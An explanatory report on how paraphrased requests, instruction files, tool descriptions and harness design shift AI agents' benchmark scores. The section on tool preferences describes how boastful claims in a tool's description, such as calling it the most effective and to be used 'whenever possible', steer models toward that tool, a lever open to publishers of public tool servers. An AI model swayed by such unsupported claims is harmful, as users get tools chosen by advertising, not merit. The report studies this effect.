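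The researchers instructed GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences, but to keep all of the original information. For τ-bench, they also told the model that plays the customer to write its later messages in a matching style. They used one harness for each benchmark. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words.

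Their measure of prompt robustness is

R = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

where Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy with the original wording and Acc_para is its accuracy with the paraphrases. An agent that solves 60% of tasks in the original wording and 48% when they are paraphrased has a robustness of 0.8. If the paraphrases happen to raise accuracy, the score stays at 1.

The same Princeton group publishes scores for individual models on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Prompt robustness on GAIA ranges from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82, according to HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The table shows five of the 15 models. The figures for the Gemini models are from HAL's *Provider* page for Google, and GPT-5.5's accuracy is from HAL's *Agent* page for that model.

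| Model | Accuracy on GAIA | Prompt robustness on GAIA | Accuracy on τ-bench | Prompt robustness on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 80.8% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 82.1% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 71.8% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 59.0% | 0.83 |

Newer models tend to handle rewording better, but even the best agents can solve noticeably fewer tasks when the wording changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 76% of the original GAIA questions but about 66% of the paraphrased ones, which gives it a prompt robustness score of 0.86. More accurate models are only somewhat more robust. Across all 15 models on GAIA, the correlation between accuracy and prompt robustness is about 0.4, and the one model with a perfect robustness score solves only 34.4% of the questions.

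#### Why GAIA suffers more

Rabanser and colleagues found that most frontier models lost little accuracy to rewording on τ-bench, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were exceptions, with slightly lower scores on τ-bench than on GAIA. The researchers attribute the overall difference to a misreading being less likely to affect later steps on τ-bench. However a customer phrases a request to change a flight, only a few tool calls make sense. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and then build on whatever it finds.

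If that is right, rewording should do more harm on GAIA's harder questions, which need more steps. The researchers found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness, although prompt robustness varied more across difficulty levels than their other robustness measures did. Another plausible explanation for the difference between the benchmarks is that a τ-bench agent can ask the customer what an unclear message means, while a GAIA agent has nobody to ask.

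#### Rewording compared with broken tools

In the same study, Rabanser and colleagues tested how agents cope when their tools fail. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy despite these faults. The researchers call it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than a rephrased request.

The two scores measure disturbances of very different sizes, so they don't show that agents handle rewording worse than errors. In the fault test, the test program interferes with 20% of tool calls, but it then retries each of these up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. The paraphrases, by contrast, changed the wording of every task.

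### What the ratio can hide

Prompt robustness compares two averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Here is an invented example with four tasks.

| Task | Successes in five attempts with the original wording | Successes with five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The paraphrases made the agent much worse at task B and improved its performance on task C by as much. These effects cancel out in the robustness score, which is 13/14, or 0.93, and suggests that wording hardly matters. A user who cares about task B would learn nothing from the score. Looking at each task separately fixes this, but the difference on task D may be due to chance. An agent that solves D about half the time could easily get three successes in one set of five attempts and two in the next, without any change in the wording.

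The cap at 1 causes a different problem, because it makes random variation look like sensitivity to wording. Chance can lower the score but can't raise it above 1. Suppose that wording has no effect on an agent, but its measured accuracy is equally likely to be 45% or 55% by chance. The original and the paraphrases then have four equally likely combinations of accuracies. In two of them the accuracies are equal and the score is 1. If the original gets 45% and the paraphrases 55%, the ratio is 1.22, which the cap reduces to 1. If it is the other way round, the score is 0.82. The four scores average 0.95, so the agent appears to lose 5% of its successes to rewording when it loses none.

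#### Repeating the original wording

To deal with both problems, a tester can run the original wording many times, split the runs into two groups, treat one group as if they were paraphrases, and calculate the same score. This is the score the agent would get if wording made no difference, so only a shortfall below it is evidence of sensitivity. The same comparison works for single tasks. If outcomes on task D differ as much between two groups of identical prompts as between originals and paraphrases, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the paraphrasing.

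Rabanser and colleagues ran the original wording repeatedly to measure how consistent the agents are, but their robustness formula uses only the average of those runs. Their data still allow a rough check on the role of chance. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that agent a prompt robustness of 0.872 and an accuracy of 60.3%, which correspond to 41 successes with paraphrases and 47 with the original wording, each out of 78 attempts. That is three attempts per task, although the paper describes five. Based on how often repeated attempts at the same task disagreed, chance alone would produce a drop this large roughly one time in 25, so one such result among the 15 models tested would be unsurprising. If wording had no effect, the expected score for an agent like this would be about 0.97 rather than 1.

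The results on GAIA are much harder to explain by chance, because it has more than six times as many tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 0.69 means its accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32%. Run-to-run variation would typically shift that difference by around two points, so the paraphrases must have caused most of the drop of more than 14 points.

The choice of tasks can also change the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a prompt robustness of 0.92 in older results on all 50 airline tasks, but it has 0.79 on the 26 tasks without known errors. Differences of a few hundredths between models on τ-bench probably mean very little.

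#### Ratios and percentage points

A ratio also makes the same loss look larger for a weak agent. The least robust model on GAIA has a prompt robustness of 0.66, but it originally solved only 12.9% of the questions, so it lost about 4 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a much better score, 0.88, but lost over 9 points. The model with the highest overall reliability rating on GAIA lost the most, nearly 16 points, because it solves 68.5% of the questions and has a prompt robustness of 0.77.

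The ratio shows what share of an agent's successes remains after the tasks are reworded. The difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many more tasks will fail when real users type the requests. Reporting both accuracies would let readers calculate either number and see when paraphrases helped.

### When a paraphrase changes the task

Paraphrases test an agent's robustness to wording only if they ask for the same thing as the original. If a paraphrase leaves out a condition, an agent may follow it correctly and still fail the benchmark's check. An agent may also succeed on a task that it couldn't otherwise do because the paraphrase gives away part of the solution.

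Rabanser and colleagues print some of GPT-4o's paraphrases, and a few of them change the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. To answer it, an agent has to identify the country, then the capital, then the population. One paraphrase mentions both France and Paris, so the agent can skip the first two steps. Another is the same question in fewer words.

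The changes are subtler in an airline example, which uses a stronger style of rewriting than the one behind the main results. In the original, the customer would like to leave after 11 AM, has three checked bags and doesn't want travel insurance. In one rewrite, the customer refuses to leave before 11, has three bags in total and wants no add-ons. A preference has become a requirement, and it is no longer clear whether all three bags are checked. The number of checked bags can affect the price of a booking, so an agent that interprets the rewrite reasonably could still leave the database in the wrong state and fail the task.

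The style used in the main test could also change the meaning of a request. The instructions to GPT-4o suggest hedges such as "I think" to make the typing realistic. But a customer who writes "I think the flight is on Friday" sounds unsure of the date, and a careful agent might check it before acting. The automatic filter on the paraphrases would not catch this change, because it removed only formatting errors and texts of fewer than ten characters.

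#### Simple edits and free rewriting

Another part of the study suggests that messy text alone is not the main difficulty. To test robustness to changes in the environment, the researchers used fixed rules to alter GAIA's questions and tool outputs, for example by putting a question in lower case, writing out a date in words, and adding "Please" at the start and "Thank you" at the end. All 15 models kept at least 91% of their accuracy. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same questions, 11 models kept less than 91%, and the lowest kept 66%.

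This gap may arise because agents have trouble with fragments and slang, which the simple rules don't produce. Alternatively, free rewriting may lose details that the rules leave intact, such as the required answer format. GAIA compares answers with an exact reference, with some allowance for formatting, so losing an instruction about units or rounding could cause an otherwise correct answer to be marked wrong. The scores alone can't separate these explanations. Someone would have to read the paraphrases on which agents failed, or give them to people who haven't seen the originals and check whether they reach the same answers.

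#### Checking that the task is the same

A paraphrase leaves a task unchanged if exactly the same results satisfy both wordings. Before running any agent, testers can list what a correct result must contain and check each paraphrase against that list. For the airline customer, the list would include the route, the date, the cabin, the earliest departure, the number of checked bags and the refusal of insurance. The rewrite above fails this check because it doesn't preserve the number of checked bags.

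The effect of wording is easiest to measure where a program can check the result, as in τ-bench. It is harder for open-ended requests, where the original wording may be vague. If the original allows two readings and a paraphrase allows only one, an agent's success rate can change even though the agent understood both texts.

Edits that deliberately change the task are a useful addition to robustness tests, because an agent can score high on robustness by paying little attention to the request. Some airline tasks are requests that the policy forbids, where the right outcome may be an unchanged database, so an agent that never changes anything could pass them in any wording. An agent can also have a perfect robustness score but rarely succeed. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a prompt robustness of 1.000 for an agent that solves only 20.5% of the tasks.

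Suppose a tester changes the flight date in a customer's request from May 20 to May 21 and changes nothing else. The agent should now book a different flight. If the tester instead paraphrases the request and keeps the date, the agent should still book the original flight. An agent that booked the same flight whatever the date would look perfectly robust in a test that used only paraphrases.

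## How standing instructions and tool descriptions steer the agent

Unlike a user's request, the system prompt, a project's instruction files and the tool descriptions stay the same from task to task. They are part of the input to every model call, so a single sentence in them can affect every decision the agent makes. A rule to run all tests after every edit adds work to every task. A rule that the job is finished once the tests pass affects when the agent stops, and the description of a search tool makes searching one of the actions the agent can choose.

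A standing instruction pushes the agent in the same direction on every task, whereas the effects of paraphrases partly cancel out across tasks. This push may help on some tasks and hurt on others, so its effect on the score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains.

The comparison of SWE-agent and OpenHands couldn't isolate the effect of their system prompts, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 changed only the text.

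### Knowing when to leave the code alone

Bug reports often stay open after someone has fixed the bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice this. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each, and then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program as it was, although the agent could still add tests or edit comments and documentation. The agent could run the project's tests and read the change history, where the fix was the latest entry. Even so, the five models tested made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

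The researchers then compared four prompts on two of the models. They put the extra wording around the bug report rather than in the system prompt, but it worked like a standing instruction because it was identical for every task.

- *Issue* contained only the bug report.
- *Edit* added a request to edit the code to address the report.
- *Reproduce* told the agent to reproduce the bug first, then fix it and check the fix.
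- *Abstain or fix* also told the agent to reproduce the bug first, but to report it and change nothing if the bug was no longer there.

The table shows how often each model correctly left the repaired code alone, and how often it solved the usual version of the same tasks, in which the bug was still present. The margins of error are four to seven points.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6: left repaired code alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6: solved open bugs | GPT-5.4 mini: left repaired code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: solved open bugs |
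|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

Sonnet's behavior on already repaired code varied by 24 points between prompts, while its success rate on open bugs varied by only 2.5 points. Every task in SWE-bench requires a change to the code, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent tends to edit code that already works.

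GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on open bugs varied more, by about eight points. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real. If it is, a developer who looked only at the usual score would prefer the Edit prompt to the bare bug report, even though the Edit prompt raised the share of unnecessary edits from 39.5% to 63.5%.

#### Why the wording worked

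The researchers used GPT-5.4 to label what Sonnet did in each trajectory. With only the bug report, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of cases. This rose to 70.0% with Reproduce and 81.5% with Abstain or fix. With these two prompts, Sonnet was about equally likely to acknowledge that the bug was already fixed (79.5% and 81.0%), but with Reproduce it was much more likely to edit the code anyway. The permission to change nothing therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra checking. On 50 trajectories that people also labeled, about 80% of GPT-5.4's labels were correct, and it found 75% of the labels people had assigned.

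More reasoning did not have a similar effect. GPT-5.4 mini left the repaired code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest. The rate was 60.5% in the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, so a difference this small is probably noise.

#### The cost on half-repaired code

An agent that is allowed to leave code unchanged may do so too often. In one test, 150 tasks started with a faulty repair by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, already applied. The bug was still there, so the agent should have changed the code. With only the bug report, Sonnet changed nothing in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The "abstain or fix" instruction raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%.

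The share of bugs solved fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini, and both drops are within the margin of error. The tasks were hard even without the faulty repair in place, when Sonnet solved only 27.3% of them and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%. The prompt thus prevented few successful repairs in this test, but it made the agents more likely to stop without trying. Stopping can be worse than a failed attempt if it leads someone to close the bug report. Which prompt is better depends on how many of a project's reports are out of date and how many describe half-repaired bugs. SWE-bench contains neither kind of report, so it can't be used to determine which prompt is better.

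### Instruction files for a project

More than 60,000 open-source projects contain an instruction file for agents, such as AGENTS.md. It typically describes the layout of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the project's conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help by running four agents on two sets of tasks. The agents were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in the Codex harness, Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code.

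One set was SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks from popular projects that have no instruction file. The researchers had a model write files for these projects, using the method that each agent's developer recommends. The other set, CTXBench, was new and had 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had supplied their own files. The table compares results with each kind of file to results with no file, averaged over the four agents.

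| Tasks | Author of the file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Model | −0.5 points | +20% |
| CTXBench | Model | −2 points | +23% |
| CTXBench | Project's developers | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). Each agent attempted each task only once, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points.

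The agents followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a program that manages Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents given these files also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took extra steps to find and reread the instruction file, although its contents were already in the context.

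Following an instruction doesn't necessarily raise the success rate, because the benchmark's tests only check whether the code works. A team may have good reasons to insist on uv even if it makes no difference to the tests. CTXBench may also underestimate how much instruction files help in practice, because the researchers had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which leaves less for the file to add.

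#### A smaller test with newer models

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, on 15 tasks and Codex, running GPT-5.5, on 17. The tasks came from three projects, and each agent attempted each task three times per condition. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. A third condition, in which the agents could look up pages of a project wiki when they needed them, didn't help either.

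This result agrees with the larger study but is weak additional evidence, because by Khatri's own calculation an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The failures that came closest to passing are more informative. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri argues that mistakes like this come from a lack of skill that a file of project conventions can't fix.

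An AGENTS.md file may have saved Claude Code time on one project, a compiler called opshin. The file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. The result is tentative because it comes from only five tasks, Khatri found it while exploring the data afterwards, and Codex was no faster with the file.

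Still, such an effect could explain why studies disagree about cost. Khatri cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files made Codex agents faster, whereas the larger study found higher costs. Instructions to run more checks add work to every task, but a warning about a slow command can save some.

### Choosing a tool by its description

The harness's developers decide how many tools to offer and how they work, but the model selects which one to call. The model is given each tool's name, description and arguments but not its code, so if two tools seem to do the same job, its choice depends mostly on their wording.

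In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model calls it. They used questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, in which each question comes with one suitable tool. They added a copy of that tool with an edited description and counted how often the model called each version correctly. Because the order of the tools also matters, they tested every pair in both orders. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

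The table shows how often the model correctly used the edited tool, divided by how often it correctly used the original. A value of 1 means the edit made no difference.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the tool the most effective one, to use "whenever possible" | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Stating that its developers actively maintain it | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Naming Google as its developer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
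| Making the description longer | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claiming more than 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adding an example of its use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Rewriting it in a professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Adding a translation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Combining several of the most effective edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Only the usage example, and perhaps the longer description, could tell the model anything useful about how to call the tool, but both had much less influence than the unsupported claim that the tool was the most effective.

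Faghih and colleagues then tested eight more models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B, BitAgent-8B, Hammer2.1-7B, ToolACE-2-8B, watt-tool-8B and xLAM-2-8B-FC-R. Averaged over all ten models, the rate of correct use was 81.8% for the tool described as the most effective and 7.3% for the tool with the original description. The reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to the claim, correctly using the tool that carried it in 87.2% of cases and almost never using the original. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

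The edits hardly changed how many questions the models handled correctly, because both tools did the same thing and either choice would work. GPT-4.1 made a correct call to at least one of the tools in 81.0% of cases with identical descriptions and in 80.6% with the combined edits. Identical tools also make the effect of wording look as large as possible, because when tools differ in what they do, the model has better reasons to prefer one and boastful wording should matter less.

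#### Tools from public servers

Agents often have to choose between similar tools because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anyone can publish an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, and any compatible agent can use it. The standard places few restrictions on how developers describe their tools.

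*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool descriptions of 10,831 public servers with their code. It used GPT-4o-mini to find problems and sort them into 18 types.

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name repeated elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning given for an argument | 3,449 |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
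| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Irrelevant details | 2,904 |

A small model found these problems, so the counts are approximate. Some of the problems are also less serious than they sound. For example, two servers that both have a tool called read_file cause trouble only if someone connects both to the same agent.

To see which problems matter, the researchers wrote better and worse descriptions for ten servers without changing the code, and had GPT-4o-mini choose tools for 1,000 requests. It chose a tool 17.8% of the time when the description made clear what the tool was for and when to use it, and 6.2% of the time when it didn't, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. Accuracy made a difference of 8.8 points, completeness 5.9 and conciseness 1.5. Clarity about the tool's purpose mattered most for short, vague requests.

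In another test, Wang and colleagues improved the description of one of five real servers with the same function, then had the model choose among them. It chose the server with the improved description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had no preference. They do not report how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the effect of the rewrite could be larger or smaller than this difference.

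Good documentation and empty advertising can both lead an agent to call a tool more often. The model can't compare a tool's description with its code, so an agent's preference for a tool is poor evidence that the tool works well.

### How training ties a model to particular names

Part of this dependence on wording comes from training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example trajectories. If the same tool name always appears with the same kind of question, the model can learn to pick the name from the question without using the description. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for correct results.

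Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy of the model with each method to answer questions about places in Beijing, using 12 tools that looked up addresses, distances and prices. They then changed one tool at a time. The ranges in the table cover three tools.

| Change | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
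|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Parameters renamed | 81–82% | 91–92% |
| Tool name replaced by a synonym | 75–82% | 88–92% |
| Tool name replaced by a random label | 60–68% | 79–91% |
| Old name kept, but its description forbids the old use | 41–57% | 64–74% |

Both models coped with renamed parameters, but random tool names hurt the fine-tuned model more. The hardest test kept a familiar tool in the list, changed its description to forbid the old use, and added a new tool for that purpose. Before this training, the model called the forbidden tool 2% to 8% of the time, depending on the tool. The rate was 8% to 23% after fine-tuning and 0% to 6% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had made the model much better at the original task but more likely to ignore a changed description.

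Lv and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model attend to tool descriptions because failed calls reduce its reward. This is plausible, but tool names were also fixed during reinforcement learning, and the experiment doesn't show directly why that model relied less on the names. They also write that robustness declines as training continues, but their figures for the fine-tuned model don't show a steady decline. With random names, its accuracy was 42% to 59% after 200 training steps and 60% to 68% after 800.

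More varied training data greatly reduced the problem. The fine-tuned model lost about half of its accuracy in the version of the forbidden-tool test where it did worst. Adding training examples with reworded tool names and descriptions cut the loss to 15%, and also adding examples of unexpected replies and fatal errors cut it to 4%.

#### The format of a tool call

Training may also make models depend on a particular format. Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, compared structured tool calls with a plain list in which the model writes yes or no next to each tool. GPT-5 chose the right tools about equally often with structured calls (80.3%) and with the list (81.9%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with structured calls (82.1%) than with the list (48.3%). Mistral 7B, which has no built-in support for structured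 calls, failed every time it had to use them.

These results suggest that models do best with the format they know from training, but the evidence is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.8% with structured calls and 61.9% with the list, a gap that may reflect a fault in how the researchers' platform connected to the model. The test also covered only single replies, not long tasks.

Companies that develop both a model and a harness now train the model on that harness's tools, as Gloaguen and colleagues note in their AGENTS.md study. Testing several companies' models in one harness may therefore favor any model already trained on that harness's tool names and formats.

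## How the harness changes the result of the same model

A harness affects the score through its code as well as its prompts and tool descriptions. In tests that kept the same model but changed the harness, scores changed by as little as less than one point and as much as more than twenty.

### What the working parts do

Most of these tests swap one complete harness for another, so they can't show which part made the difference. A few change something smaller.

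#### Retries and other routine work

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) moved routine work from the harness to the model. In their benchmark, an agent downloads trade records from a simulated data service that returns them page by page, repeats some records and sometimes fails. The agent has to fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest. In the original harness, code does all of this and the model only fills in a few values, such as which query to run. In the stripped-down harness, the model has the same three tools but does everything itself.

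In each harness, seven models each made five attempts at a task with duplicated records. The score is F1, which is 1 if the agent submits exactly the right records and 0 if it submits none of them.

| Model | Harness does the routine work | Model does the routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.00 |
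| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the original harness, all seven models submitted identical data, so the score gave no information about the models. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, while Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5.

In the other column, GPT-4o mini scored low because it never submitted anything, and GPT-4o scored low because it tended to ask for page 0, which was off by one. In 30 further attempts, GPT-4o succeeded all 14 times it tried another page number and failed all 16 times it didn't. A few lines of code that count the pages would prevent this failure.

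#### Tools and file editing

More tools give a model more ways to act, but their descriptions take up context and the model has more chances to choose badly. DeepSeek (2026) tested its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in several modes of its own harness. Minimal mode offers one tool, which runs shell commands, while Standard mode offers 26, including web search. The model scored higher in Minimal mode on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of software tasks (72.6% against 70.5%), and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (90.6% against 85.8%). Web search couldn't have helped on Terminal-Bench, because DeepSeek ran that benchmark without network access. DeepSeek had also trained the model extensively in Minimal mode, which may explain the result as much as the smaller number of tools does.

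Tools for editing files can cause failures unrelated to understanding the task. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model created the required script, but its attempts to overwrite and edit it failed. After several more tries, the model deleted the file and stopped, so the benchmark had no script to test. According to Guo and colleagues, *SWE-agent* was the first paper to show that redesigning the interface between a model and a computer can make the same model substantially more successful.

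#### What stays in the context

A harness that compresses or trims the history saves space but may remove something the model needs. But removing old turns can help. In the word-adding test by Sinha and colleagues, it made models less likely to repeat their earlier mistakes.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses that receive labeled examples and help the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, sort texts into categories. A simple harness that showed the model all the examples added about 12,300 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question and reached 40.8% accuracy. A harness that selected and arranged the examples more carefully reached 48.6% with slightly less context, 11,400 tokens. ACE, a well-known hand-designed harness, used 50,800 tokens and reached only 40.9%. Sorting texts takes a single answer rather than a long series of actions, so these figures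 may not carry over to the compaction of a coding agent's history. DeepSeek chose Claude Code for one security benchmark specifically because of how it compacts long sessions, but that doesn't show how much the compaction helps.

#### Error messages and self-checking

Self-Harness is a method in which a model examines its own failed attempts and proposes small changes to its harness. The changes that passed testing addressed each model's particular failures. For Qwen3.5, one change makes the harness add a warning after a tool error, telling the model to create any missing file immediately. Another tells the model never to repeat a failed command unchanged. With these changes, Qwen3.5 recreated the file in the script task above, repaired it and checked the output. GLM-5 would install a program in one shell session and lose access to it in the next, so its new instructions tell it to make such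 environment changes permanent and check that they worked.

On SWE-bench Verified, the harness changes that were kept were mainly about checking the repaired code, for example by running it. Success rates rose by 3.5 percentage points for GLM-5, 6.5 for MiniMax M2.5 and 22.0 for Qwen3.5. These gains are the combined effect of several changes, so they only roughly indicate how much self-checking helps. They are consistent with the earlier evidence that a model corrects itself better when it gets feedback from the environment on what went wrong.

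#### Budgets and stopping rules

A time limit can affect the score as much as a change of model, and a short limit can make a model seem much less capable than it is. DeepSeek tested one agent on ProgramBench, a set of large programming tasks, and counted an attempt as successful if it passed at least 95% of the hidden tests. The success rate was 12.8% with a one-hour limit and 20.4% with an eight-hour limit. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of long software tasks, the average score rose from 10.5% after one hour to 28.2% after 20 hours.

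Output limits can make a task impossible to complete. One task in the trade-data benchmark required the model to write out 750 records in a single submission, which exceeded the output limit. Even a perfect agent would therefore have scored below 0.5, so the researchers left the task out of their main results.

A harness can also interrupt an agent that is making no progress. After 50 tool messages, the version that Self-Harness produced for MiniMax M2.5 prompts the model to stop repeating itself, summarize what is known and take the smallest remaining step.

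### One model in several harnesses

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks. A typical task is to produce a spreadsheet or a report from documents in several languages. Two of the harnesses are Claude Code and Codex. The others are OpenClaw, an open-source harness with tools for files, shell commands and Python, and Hermes, which gives the model only a shell. Each attempt had a 30-minute limit. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

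| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 | 0.225 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.709 | 0.800 | 0.612 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.793 | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.758 | 0.797 | 0.089 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.887 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.801 | 0.782 | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.059 |
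| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.837 | 0.808 | 0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.781 | 0.009 |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first of the eight models in Claude Code and sixth in Codex. Anyone who tested only in Codex would have preferred GLM-5.1 to Opus. GLM-5.1 scores almost the same in every harness.

The exact spreads may not be reliable. Although the paper labels these scores Pass@1, each is the best of three runs rather than the average, which favors combinations whose results vary a lot. When Li and colleagues took the best of three attempts at each task separately, the spread for Opus 4.8 shrank to 0.141 and the one for GPT-5.5 grew to 0.102. The paper also gives two different scores for GPT-5.5 in Hermes, 0.837 and 0.819, which differ by twice the whole spread of GLM-5.1. These problems can't easily explain Opus 4.8's gap of more than 20 points, but differences of a few points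 in the table may mean nothing.

#### A small matrix on τ-bench

In the same study as the trade-data test, Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. One uses structured tool calls, one adds worked examples, and the other two ask for actions as text, one with written reasoning and one without. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by up to 0.267. It also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in the harness without written reasoning and came last in the one with it.

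Each combination of model and harness attempted each of 15 tasks only once, so a difference of 0.267 amounts to four tasks. If an agent succeeds about half the time, two independent sets of 15 attempts typically differ by about 0.18 by chance. The 0.267 gap is also the largest of 18 comparisons (six pairs of harnesses for each of three models). The researchers describe the noise as of the same order as the spread, so the matrix is weak evidence that these harnesses differ at all.

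#### Similar success at very different cost

Changing the harness can greatly change how many tokens a model uses without changing its success rate much. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For each model, success rates differed by no more than eight percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest of these gaps was statistically significant. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

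Part of the reason may be that many harnesses send the whole history again with every call. If each step adds d tokens, an attempt with n steps processes

d + 2d + … + nd = d × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. An attempt that is six times as long therefore costs roughly 36 times as much, even if the extra steps achieve nothing. Storing the processed history reduces the price of these repeated tokens but not their number.

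Each harness also had its own typical failures. Failed attempts in Goose mostly involved faulty reasoning, those in OpenHands-SDK mostly failed during verification or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode mostly idled in a loop until time ran out. Both models showed the same pattern, which suggests that the harnesses caused it. An agent that idles for half an hour is considerably worse for a waiting user than one that fails in two minutes, although both count as one failure.

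### Why a harness suits one model and not another

#### Training in a particular harness

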